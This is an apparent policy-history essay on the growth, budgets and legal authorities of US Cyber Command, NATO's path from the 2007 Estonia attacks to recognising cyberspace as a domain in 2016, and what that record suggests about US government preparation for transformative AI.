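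The command's next change in status took much longer. In 2012, officials began discussing whether to make it a full combatant command. Congress required the change in a 2016 law, and it took effect on 4 May 2018. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2024), a research institute that favors a separate cyber service, says the command gained a direct line to the Secretary of Defense and more authority to request money.

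A former official in the Pentagon's cyber policy office thought people had exaggerated the importance of the change. In CNAS's *Getting to Ground Truth on the Elevation of U.S. Cyber Command* (2017), a commentary from a Washington think tank, the official reported finding nothing new that Cyber Command could do as a full combatant command. The official did not oppose elevation, but thought that separating the command's leadership from the NSA's would matter more. This is compatible with FDD's account, because elevation gave the command's leader better access and more influence over budgets but did not add a mission.

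The command's forces grew substantially. Its headquarters began with about 500 posts and had 1,778 military and civilian staff by 2020. The 6,187 posts approved for its teams in 2012 were for a field force, so comparing them with the original 500 exaggerates the growth. Warner notes that the command and its service components already had roughly 11,000 people when the teams were being planned. Much of the work was therefore sorting existing people into standard teams and training them to a common level.

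The table shows how the department planned to divide the 133 teams, which together make up the Cyber Mission Force.

| Type of team | Number | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| National Mission Teams | 13 | Defending the country against major cyberattacks |
| National Support Teams | 8 | Analysis and planning for the National Mission Teams |
| Combat Mission Teams | 27 | Operations in support of other combatant commands |
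| Combat Support Teams | 17 | Analysis and planning for the Combat Mission Teams |
| National Cyber Protection Teams | 18 | Protecting networks as part of the national mission |
| Service Cyber Protection Teams | 24 | Protecting the services' networks |
| Other Cyber Protection Teams | 26 | Protecting the combatant commands' and the department's shared networks |

Of the 133 teams, 68 were for protecting networks. The services took until 2016 to create all the teams, and even in 2018 a "fully operational" team was not necessarily fully staffed. At the start of 2020 the force had 5,094 active-duty members and civilians, enough to fill about 82 percent of the posts approved in 2012. That count may leave out some reservists, so the gap could be smaller. In 2022 the department received authorization for up to 14 more teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential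 Cyber Military Service* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

### A budget that counts different things

Cyber Command's budget seems to have grown more than thirtyfold since 2010, but the figures count different things.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About $120 million | The new headquarters |
| 2013 | $191 million | The command's own budget |
| 2014 | $447 million | The command's own budget as the teams were forming |
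| 2020 | $596 million | The command's own budget; the services still paid for most of the force |
| 2027 (request) | $4.1 billion or about $4.5 billion | The command, including much of the money for equipping and running the teams |
| 2027 (request) | $7.7 billion | All the department's cyberspace operations, including some NSA work |

The biggest change in what Cyber Command's budget covers came in 2024, when the command took over planning and managing much of the money for the Cyber Mission Force under a law passed in 2021. That moved roughly $2 billion a year into its budget, so perhaps half of the increase since 2020 is money the services previously controlled. The transfer still matters because the commander can now decide what to buy for the teams without having to persuade four services to buy it.

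Even the latest figure for Cyber Command's budget is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service puts the command's share of the 2027 request at $4.1 billion, while The Record's *New cyber force would cost up to $11 billion to start* puts it at about $4.5 billion.

### Permission to attack

Obama's 2012 directive set the rules for cyber operations outside American networks, and those rules delayed some missions in the campaign against the Islamic State. Cyber Command had discovered that the group ran its worldwide media through a handful of accounts and servers. Some of the servers were outside Iraq and Syria, so the command had to consult other agencies and get White House approval. One night in November 2016, operators took control of ten of these accounts and servers and locked out the people who ran them.

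In 2018 Congress and President Trump loosened the rules. A law passed that August confirmed that secret military operations in cyberspace could count as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action. It also allowed the president to order Cyber Command to disrupt sustained campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Trump replaced Obama's procedures with a new directive, which is still classified.

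These changes affected the command's work more than its promotion that May did. Within months it was running operations to protect the midterm elections, and it began sending teams to look for intruders on other governments' networks, at those governments' invitation. Defining cyberspace as a domain did little to bring about the new rules, because the department had done that ten years earlier. Warner attributes the change largely to frustration that threats of retaliation had not stopped foreign hackers.

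It is harder to say how much the operations achieved. Warner, the command's own historian, calls its offensive achievements "more modest" than its defensive ones, and his judgment carries some weight because he had good reason to be generous.

### What stayed the same

In 2012 Alexander asked Congress for a single standard for cyber personnel across the services. In June 2026 people who had worked on the problem were still making much the same complaint on a press call, transcribed by FDD (2026), where members of a private commission on cyber forces presented their findings.

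Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, complained that none of the services asks potential recruits whether they can program in Python. He said the Navy tries to steer recruits with outstanding test scores into nuclear power. In his view, the services have nearly enough cyber personnel overall but too few at the highest skill level. They also pay differently for the same work, so a soldier may sit beside a less qualified sailor who earns more.

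Congress had tried to fix the pay problem. Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member who co-chaired the commission, pointed out that Cyber Command has had legal authority over incentive pay and the length of assignments since 2017. But the law requires the command to act "in coordination with" the heads of the services, and he said it had never been able to use that authority.

In October 2026 the Pentagon was about to introduce a new incentive pay program. Days before the start, it let the services keep their existing programs for another year because many troops were facing pay cuts (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*). The delay protected those troops but also preserved the inequality.

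Montgomery and Stiefel both want a separate cyber service, so they have reason to emphasize the present system's faults, but their account is consistent with what officials have done. In November 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth approved a plan to give Cyber Command more authority over training and equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* reports that former officers and officials saw the plan partly as an attempt to head off demands for a new service. The Department of Defense called it a "comprehensive overhaul", which suggests that the existing arrangements were not working.

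The domain label also did not settle who in the Pentagon is in charge of cyber operations. The department's chief information officer and its assistant secretary for cyber policy disagree about what counts as one, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. The assistant secretary's office says the law puts it in charge of these operations. The chief information officer considers them part of general cybersecurity, and therefore her responsibility. The dispute resembles the 1990s argument over whether network defense was combat or a technical service.

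### Is cyberspace a domain at all?

Some critics think the label was a mistake from the start. Martin Libicki, then a researcher at RAND, argued this in a 2012 article, *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain*. Like Kreuzer later, he objected that people can rebuild networks, and he added that an intruder can get in only through weaknesses in the system or its users. Unlike a captured hill, a hacker's way in may disappear as soon as an administrator installs a patch. Libicki worried that the label would make officers think about maneuver and superiority instead of particular effects, such as keeping a supply system running or disabling an enemy radar.

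In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Thomas Rid objected to the word "warfighting" in "warfighting domain". He argued that an act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means to an end and serve a political purpose. No cyberattack he knew of met all three conditions. He classified cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states also carry out in peacetime.

The usual reply, which the Pentagon gave in 2011, is that "domain" is an organizing device. On this view, people can use the word without believing that networks resemble the sea. Hayden, the former NSA director, called the concept "liberating", and it let officers start from ideas they already knew.

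This is a good answer to Rid, because armed forces need to prepare to fight in networks even if no war takes place only there. During the campaign against the Islamic State, for example, American-led forces knew where the group's main command posts were but not its reserve ones. They used cyber and space capabilities to make the main posts unusable, watched where the commanders moved, and bombed those places. The operation was plainly part of a war, although it took weeks to plan and its benefits lasted only about a week.

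The reply is less convincing against Libicki, because people rarely use the label only to organize forces. Nakasone's comparison with the Navy is the kind of reasoning Libicki warned about. The continuing differences among the services also suggest that the label has not worked especially well, if its main purpose is to organize forces. Libicki would probably say that the department could have organized its cyber forces without calling cyberspace a domain. Stiefel concludes, by contrast, that the department hasn't taken the idea far enough.

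### The proposal for a Cyber Force

Stiefel told reporters on the FDD call that the United States has built services for four of its five domains, and that he saw no reason why cyberspace deserved one any less. He compared the situation to the 1920s and 1930s, when the Army ran military aviation. Edward Cardon, a former head of Army Cyber Command and the commission's other co-chair, said each service has to recruit for its own domain first, so finding good hackers is important to the Navy but can never be its top priority.

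The commission, run by FDD and another research institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, published its plan in June 2026. It proposed a Cyber Force of about 20,000 active-duty personnel, up to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians. All the uniformed members would be commissioned or warrant officers. Setting it up would take 12 to 18 months. Breaking Defense's *A Cyber Force budget would require at least $10 billion* (2026) gives the minimum estimated cost in its title, and the top of the commission's range is $11 billion. The Congressional Research Service also cites estimates of $20 billion a year to run such a service, well over twice the department's entire 2027 request for cyberspace operations.

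The commissioners started from the assumption that the president had already ordered a Cyber Force, so their plan is not independent evidence that the country needs one. The plan is more useful as a description of what the new service would and would not do. The Cyber Force would mainly handle offensive and defensive operations. The existing services would continue to run most of their own networks, which Cardon said they often design for their own needs. The people who install patches and manage accounts would mostly stay in those services, with the same promotion boards.

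Nakasone and his successor, Timothy Haugh, oppose a new service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*, they told a National Academies committee that creating one would take too long, risk a top-heavy bureaucracy and cause confusion about who defends the other services' networks. Montgomery thinks former commanders take the proposal as criticism of their own work. That may be part of why they object, but the commission's plan also gives them reason to worry about networks, because it would put many of the military's best defenders in a different service from the people who run the systems.

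Other critics fear that a Cyber Force would be too far removed from the infantry divisions and fleets that need its help. They also worry that it would isolate computer operations even more from electronic warfare and psychological operations. The Pentagon spent about 15 years separating these specialties, and some analysts now think it went too far.

The best case for waiting to create a cyber force is that Hegseth's plan is new and might work. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force*, reply that the reforms could lay the groundwork for a new service. Cardon pointed out that if the services stay as they are, the reforms would lead to Cyber Command's leader being responsible for using cyber forces, producing them and running the NSA, which he called "three huge jobs on one person".

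In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14–13 against an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have created a Cyber Force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed putting the force under the Army, much as the Space Force belongs to the Department of the Air Force. Novelly reports that nine Democrats and four Republicans voted for the amendment, while ten Republicans and four Democrats voted against it. The main argument against it was that senators should wait for a National Academies study, which Congress had ordered in an earlier defense bill and which was due to finish later in the year. Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the committee's cyber panel, also thought AI was changing the field too quickly to be sure this was the right time.

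The committee's bill instead orders an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources for its growing responsibilities. It would also put one new under secretary in charge of both cyber policy and the department's information technology, to end the dispute between the chief information officer and the assistant secretary. Congress was still working on the final defense bill in early December 2026.

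## NATO's path to recognition, 2007–2016

On 27 April 2007, hackers began attacking the websites of Estonia's president, parliament, police and main news outlets. Estonia had joined NATO three years earlier. Article 5 of the alliance's founding treaty requires members to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, but they had never agreed whether flooding websites with junk data could count as an armed attack. NATO did not recognize cyberspace as a domain until 2016.

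### Three weeks in Estonia

The attacks followed the Estonian government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the center of Tallinn. The move set off riots and angered Russia. NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from a NATO-accredited research center, describes two waves. In the first, people on Russian-language forums shared simple tools for overloading websites. The second, which began on 4 May, used rented networks of hijacked computers and also hit banks.

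The attacks on Estonia were mostly denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of computers send requests to a website until it can no longer respond to real visitors. They are hard to filter out because the requests look much like ordinary ones. They usually cause no lasting damage, and the site works again when the requests stop. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly on 19 May.

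The online services of Estonia's two largest banks were down for about 45 to 90 minutes, and customers temporarily could not send money abroad. The website of the newspaper *Postimees* was at times unreachable. Television kept working, and nobody seems to have attacked the power grid. NATO StratCom COE calls the effect "devastating" and cites an estimated cost of billions of euros without giving a source. That estimate is hard to believe, since Estonia's economy produced about €16 billion that year.

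Estonia's foreign minister said the 2007 cyberattacks came from computers in Russian government agencies, but hackers may have hijacked those computers too. Russia denied involvement and refused to help the investigation. Estonia convicted one person, a student who had attacked a political party's website. NATO's spokesman said only that such attacks were very hard to trace.

NATO sent experts to Estonia, and its secretary general agreed that the attacks had "a security dimension". According to AFCEA, other countries refused many of Estonia's requests to host backup copies of its websites because they were afraid of becoming targets themselves. Governments with that fear were unlikely to go to war over the attacks.

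The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *e-Estonia* (2017) concludes that NATO's defense policies, and Article 5 in particular, were ill-equipped for an attack like the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. The treaty dates from 1949, and its drafters had invasions in mind. In 2007 the alliance had no agreed threshold for when a cyberattack would trigger Article 5, no proof of who was responsible, and no forces suited to the problem.

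NATO had some experience of defending itself against cyberattacks. *Lagging colossus or a mature cyber-alliance?* recounts that hackers took down the alliance's official website during the Kosovo war of 1999, and that its spokesman, Jamie Shea, apologized publicly. Cyber defense had been on NATO's political agenda since a summit in 2002, according to CCDCOE's *North Atlantic Treaty Organisation*. But the alliance had concentrated on its own networks, and its members were responsible for theirs.

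### From a first policy to a domain

NATO adopted its first cyber defense policy in January 2008, less than nine months after the attacks began. It provided for assistance to members that requested it during an attack. In May the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence opened in Tallinn. It does research and runs training and exercises but commands no forces. Estonia had proposed the center in 2004, so its officials, like Alexander in Washington, already had a solution when a crisis made others interested.

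Three months later, Russia invaded Georgia while hackers attacked Georgian websites. Defence24's *Evolution of the cyber within NATO* credits this war with influencing *Active Engagement, Modern Defence*, the strategy that NATO's leaders adopted in Lisbon in November 2010. The leaders wrote that cyberattacks could "reach a threshold that threatens national and Euro-Atlantic prosperity, security and stability". They promised to bring all NATO bodies under centralized protection and to help coordinate national defenses. But they also wrote that NATO did not consider any country its adversary and wanted a "true strategic partnership" with Russia, so the alliance had little reason to declare cyberspace a warfighting domain.

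Defense ministers agreed in June 2011 to revise the 2008 policy and write an action plan (NATO, 2011). The next major change came at the Wales summit in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea. In NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration*, the leaders affirmed that cyber defense was part of collective defense and that they would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to invoke Article 5 after a cyberattack. ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list* pointed out that the alliance took this step without enough capacity to respond to a large attack.

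At Warsaw in July 2016, NATO leaders recognized cyberspace as "a domain of operations", according to the communiqué quoted in Security Affairs' *NATO Warsaw summit 2016, what about cyber security?*. They also adopted the Cyber Defence Pledge, in which each government promised to strengthen its national networks. The pledge, published by NATO, contains seven commitments and calls for an annual assessment. One commitment is to provide "adequate resources", but it sets no figure, whereas in 2014 the same governments had agreed to aim to spend 2 percent of national income on defense. In the commentary *North Atlantic cyber defense*, Rolland, a French foreign ministry official, connects the pledge to Article 3 of the treaty, which requires members to maintain their own ability to resist attack. The promise of help under Article 5 is easier to keep if every member has maintained that ability.

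NATO recognized cyberspace as a domain at its Warsaw summit on 8 and 9 July 2016. In *NATO*, Shea (2017), by then a senior official responsible for emerging threats, presents the decision as a response to the alarming events of that year, including the leak of Democratic Party emails and an attack that cut off major American websites. But WikiLeaks published the emails two weeks after the summit, and the attack came in October. Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where hackers had cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, is a better explanation.

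### Obstacles peculiar to an alliance

NATO decides by consensus, so one government can block a statement or weaken it. In 2021 the United States, Britain and Canada blamed China for a large intrusion into Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. The North Atlantic Council, where all the members sit, said only that it "acknowledge[d]" their statements and called on all states to act responsibly. The Council deliberates in private, so it is hard to tell whether any member held up the domain decision this way.

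Governments with good hacking tools did not want to share them with NATO, because by 2016 it had 28 members who might leak them. The alliance therefore decided not to develop offensive capabilities of its own, so its commanders could defend in cyberspace but could attack only if a member volunteered.

Some members could barely defend themselves. After the Warsaw summit, governments rated their own defenses in seven areas on a scale from advanced to relative beginner, according to Shea. Weak members needed shared information most, but Shea warned that more capable allies might withhold sensitive information from members with insecure networks, since an intruder there could read it. By May 2017, 21 of the 28 members had signed a new agreement on sharing intelligence and managing crises with NATO headquarters. Shea also hoped members would start to send early warnings, not only reports "several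 weeks after attacks have taken place".

The uncertainty about the threshold for Article 5 was partly deliberate. Sorin Ducaru, a senior NATO official, said in Breaking Defense's *NATO hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014) that "Article 5 was never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold". Members had invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the treaty's drafters had never imagined. NATO has a sound reason not to publish a threshold, because an attacker could then stay just below it. But ambiguity also allows members to disagree in the middle of a crisis. In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for disabling government services and considered invoking Article 5, but did not.

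There is less direct evidence that governments feared appearing to militarize the Internet. The main sign is how carefully they described the decision. The leaders reaffirmed NATO's "defensive mandate" in the same sentence that recognized the domain, and NATO (2017) wrote in a factsheet that recognition "does not change NATO's mandate". Officials seldom offer such reassurance unless they expect objections. The concern probably influenced the wording of the decision more than its timing.

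Buying equipment was also a serious problem. Shea wrote that NATO took 16 years on average to put a package of new capabilities in place, while information technology risked becoming obsolete every two or three years.

### What recognition changed

When NATO's leaders recognized the domain, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that this meant "more focus on cyber training and planning" (NATO 2016). Recognition changed what military staff had to protect. Shea describes a move from "information assurance", such as a technician protecting NATO's email, to "mission assurance". An officer planning to send troops to Lithuania now also had to ask whether hackers could close the port where they would land, and what the troops would do if their own network failed.

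In February 2017 NATO defense ministers approved a plan to put the domain concept fully into practice by 2019. The alliance's top military commander set up a cyber division, and planners began adding cyber defense to operational plans. In July 2018 NATO leaders announced a Cyberspace Operations Centre at the military headquarters in Belgium. The center monitors the networks and coordinates NATO's operations there. It is much weaker than US Cyber Command because it has no attack teams and cannot give orders to national ones.

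The 2018 summit also endorsed a way for members to use their hacking tools on NATO's behalf without sharing them. For example, a NATO commander who wants an enemy radar disabled during an air operation can request that effect. A member with a suitable method can volunteer, and if the alliance approves the operation politically, the member's own specialists carry it out under national command. NATO learns whether the radar is off, but not how the specialists disabled it. Britain and the United States were among the first to offer their capabilities.

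A NATO commander still needs a backup plan, especially since an ally may withdraw its help at any time. American commanders also needed one under the similar method that Bryan's task force used.

Outsiders wanted NATO to go further. In Defense News' *Cyber ambiguity* (2018), a researcher at the National Defense University said it was unclear how the alliance could be more aggressive under its existing rules. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president during the 2007 attacks, was among those calling for a separate "cyber NATO" of countries cooperating on digital defense. A smaller group could share secrets more easily, but it would probably leave out the weakest members, whose networks the others also depend on.

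NATO's leaders have since made the threshold for Article 5 somewhat clearer. By their 2023 summit in Vilnius, they held that a series of smaller cyberattacks could together amount to an armed attack. This closed a loophole, since most hostile activity consists of many minor intrusions. At the same summit they made new promises about cyber defense but classified them, according to The Record's *NATO allies’ new cyber pledges to remain classified*. Voters therefore can't check whether their governments have kept them. In 2024 the leaders agreed to create an integrated cyber defense center in Belgium.

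On 13 July 2026, the North Atlantic Council condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" and said it had strengthened its framework for including cyber effects in operations, but did not explain how (NATO, 2026). In 2007, NATO's spokesman had declined to say who was attacking Estonia, so members have become more willing to accuse Russia together. Even so, the Council only took note of British and EU statements on Russia's links to cybercriminals. No cyberattack has yet led NATO to invoke Article 5.

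### Was NATO slow?

The table compares the two paths, starting each from the event that usually opens the story.

| Step | United States | Since June 1997 | NATO | Since April 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organized response | JTF-CND, December 1998 | 1½ years | Cyber defense policy, January 2008 | 9 months |
| Doctrine recognizes the domain | May 2008 | 10 years 11 months | July 2016 | 9 years 3 months |
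| Headquarters | Cyber Command ordered, June 2009 | 12 years | Operations center announced, July 2018 | 11 years 3 months |
| Forces | 133 teams at full operation, mid-2018 | about 21 years | No attack forces; members lend effects | – |

The intervals look similar, but they make NATO's progress seem better than it was. A policy is easier to produce than a task force, and NATO's operations center has only a coordinating role, while Cyber Command has command authority. NATO could also copy the American example. Counting from the loss of its website in 1999, NATO took 17 years to recognize cyberspace as a domain.

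But NATO recognized cyberspace fairly quickly by its own standards. The United States had listed both space and cyberspace as domains by 2004. NATO recognized cyberspace in 2016 and space only in 2019.

Some evidence suggests that NATO was waiting for its strongest members. In June 2016 Security Affairs said the coming decision was aligned with American strategy, and Shea wrote that NATO would need to learn from the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands, which had already moved in this direction. NATO relies on its members for nearly all its forces, so it could hardly plan cyber operations before some of them had units to lend. Those members also had to be willing to discuss their units, and the Pentagon published no doctrine on offensive operations until October 2014.

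That explains the delay up to about 2014 better than the delay from then until 2016. At the 2014 Wales summit, NATO leaders agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and they could also have told their commanders to prepare for operations in cyberspace. Ordinary alliance procedure seems the most likely reason they did not, since major decisions tend to wait for the next summit.

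The 2007 attacks on Estonia played a role closer to that of Eligible Receiver than to that of the 2008 breach, which led Gates to merge two headquarters within months. The attacks persuaded governments that the problem was real and gave Estonia an audience for a proposal it had already made. But they hit a member's civilian websites rather than NATO's own military networks, so no commander lost the use of any system, and NATO had no cyber headquarters to merge. CCDCOE, which owes its existence partly to the attacks, credits them only with starting a "gradual shift". Without them, NATO would probably still have recognized the domain after Crimea, but with less groundwork done.

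## What the case suggests about recognizing transformative AI

The United States took almost 11 years after the 1997 exercise to define cyberspace as a domain, and NATO took nine after the attacks on Estonia. Some writers see delays like these as a warning about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society and power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Others think the main mistake with cyberattacks was to accept frightening stories that went beyond the evidence, and that people are now repeating it with AI.

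### Writers for and against the comparison

*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) makes the most careful case for the comparison. It groups artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, with the Internet and radio as "non-kinetic" technologies. These have no military effect until someone connects them to equipment such as a fighter jet or a water plant. Governments have signed binding treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons but have only informal arrangements for hacking, partly because leaders feel less urgency about intangible harms. The essay is about international agreements, but its argument also fits the Pentagon, where Hayden complained that nobody in cyber had yet sunk a battleship.

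*What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, by Stewart Gloster and Bruce, is more hopeful. It argues that cybersecurity matured when people turned good practice into adaptable standards, and that the same can happen in AI. This is a generous account of cybersecurity, since for decades the Pentagon had rules about passwords and patches that it often ignored.

Hardly anyone applies the 1997 exercise itself to AI. *The Lessons Learned in Cybersecurity 25 Years Ago*, a blog post from the software company Splunk, does, but it wrongly describes Solar Sunrise as an attack on critical infrastructure.

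Tom Johansmeyer argues in *AI and Cyber* (2025), published by the British defense research institute RUSI, that AI is following the path of "cyber war". Two RAND analysts announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, and the idea went largely unchallenged for almost 20 years, although the predicted war never arrived. Johansmeyer notes that warnings about AI often rely on words like "could" and "may", and worries that these warnings distract from present dangers. Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) adds a motive for such warnings, arguing that officials and contractors gained from talk of catastrophic cyberattacks when the common problem was espionage, and that AI companies now gain from talk of superintelligence.

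Both are largely right about the history, but a claim can be true even when the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. The NSA gained influence from Eligible Receiver, for example, but its red team did get into the command center. Their judgments of AI have also held up poorly. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2041 at "approximately zero", which was already overconfident in 2025 and is harder to defend after the progress of 2026.

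### The steering committee on future AI

The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to prepare for such systems. U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee, and its members include the services' second-ranking officers and four under secretaries.

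The committee must write policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AGI, forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries might do with it, and consider how commanders could override it. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. It expires at the end of 2027. Its name in a Senate bill of July 2025 was still the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

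Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its busy members might delegate the work to subordinates with less power. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the department's plans. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed, and nothing published since seems to have settled whether it does. The law doesn't require the department to announce the committee, so it may well be meeting.

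### Do the old obstacles have counterparts?

None of these writers checks the government's handling of AI for each of the obstacles in the cyber case. The parallels below are therefore inferences from official documents and news reports, and some are much stronger than others.

Examples of AI being absorbed into existing categories are easy to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that Congress put AI in a subtitle of "Cyberspace-Related Matters". Timperlake (2026), in *Organizing for War-Winning AI*, proposes going further by putting AI research inside Cyber Command, whose commander already has two jobs. Cyberspace, which was itself treated as part of information operations for years, is now a category that absorbs AI.

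What the department builds matters more than the headings in a law. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The department had asked for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that this would be the 12th combatant command, and Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component. The Pentagon has thus moved quickly on the form of AI that most resembles a weapon, as Dumbacher's argument would predict, but a command for drones has no obvious responsibility for an AI model that finds flaws in software.

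Names have also changed faster than organizations. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI on 29 September. The Pentagon's AI office took the new name in November but kept the same mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The Joint Chiefs' 2004 listing of cyberspace as a domain also had little effect at first.

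The parallel with technical support holds only in part, because using AI has high status. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive rules not set by law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But officials also advertise a clerical benefit. The Pentagon's technology chief said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, Fortune (2026) reported.

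Checking and maintaining AI systems has much lower standing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on a GAO audit, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO had found a similar shortage in 2001 in the Pentagon's program for preventing computer intrusions. *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Slayton, 2020) gives an example of the harm neglected maintenance can do. In 1991, a Patriot battery that had run for days without a restart failed to stop an Iraqi missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers a day before the patch arrived.

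The secrecy around cyber policy has a clear counterpart in AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Officials have good reason to hide test questions and methods of attack, but less reason to hide the rules for deciding who gets access, just as they had less reason to hide cyber policy in the 2000s. Corporate secrecy is new. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, estimates that in early 2026 AI companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The gap may have grown, since Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold far more powerful models than they sell.

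There is less evidence of rivalry over AI than of responsibility spread thinly. The table lists the main bodies with a part in it.

| Task | Body | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for AI beyond today's systems | Steering committee | Report due January 2027 |
| Assessing models the Pentagon uses | Team under the Pentagon's AI chief | Framework due June 2027 |
| Access to companies' models before release | NSA-led group | Ordered June 2026 |
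| Testing models for national security risks | Task force announced by NIST | Announced May 2026 |
| Guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage | NSA's AI Security Center | Ordered December 2025 |
| Drones and robots | Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced September 2026 |

The Pentagon's AI office looks like the natural owner, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2024 that its role was unclear to the rest of the department. In 2025 the department moved the office from under the Deputy Secretary to the research and engineering office. Some analysts feared the move would reduce its influence, but in Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), one of its leaders says the move lets it work faster. In June 2026 a House member filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would give the AI office an "AGI Preparedness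 Initiative". The initiative would overlap with the steering committee.

The table also shows the old civilian-military division. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and the NSA to the Defense Department, and both now help examine the same companies' models. The arguments over expertise and trust from the dispute between DHS and the NSA apply again. I know of no public evidence that this division has slowed anything so far.

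### Eighteen months at the pace of AI

JTF-CND began work about 18 months after Eligible Receiver. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Eighteen months would hold five doublings:

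18 ÷ 3.6 = 5, and 2⁵ = 32

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 32 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

As a rough check, time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and grew about 27-fold over the next 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months on average. METR changed its tasks during that period, so the starting and ending figures are not strictly comparable.

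The calculation assumes that the pace will hold, so it is not a forecast. If doubling took twice as long, 18 months would bring a factor of about 6 instead of 32. At the original pace, a period as long as the 12 years before Gates ordered Cyber Command would bring 40 doublings, reaching a task that would take one person about 14 billion years of full-time work. A time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate on a particular set of tasks. It doesn't measure military power or danger, so a 32-fold increase doesn't make a model 32 times as threatening.

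The arithmetic does show that a plan can go out of date while officials are still agreeing on it. That was hardly a problem in 1998, because the intruders of 1997 and 1998 both relied on basic weaknesses, and a task force designed for the 1997 intruders was still suited to those of 1998. Healey (2013), in *Learn cyber conflict history, or doom yourself to repeat it*, observes that cyber conflict changed only gradually over 25 years, even though the technology changed fast.

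The Pentagon's current schedule for AI is about as slow as the one for JTF-CND. The defense act gives the department until June 2027, more than 17 months after the act became law, to develop a standard way to assess AI models. The department then has until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses. A framework written around particular models would be obsolete before anyone applied it, so the team would do better to specify how to retest each new model.

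### Faster reactions in 2026

Other parts of the government have moved much faster. In the spring, AI models that could write working exploits on their own "rattled Washington", according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). One executive interviewed for the article called Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call. In May the government announced that it would test leading models before release, a sharp reversal of its hands-off policy according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The order of 2 June then told an NSA-led group to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

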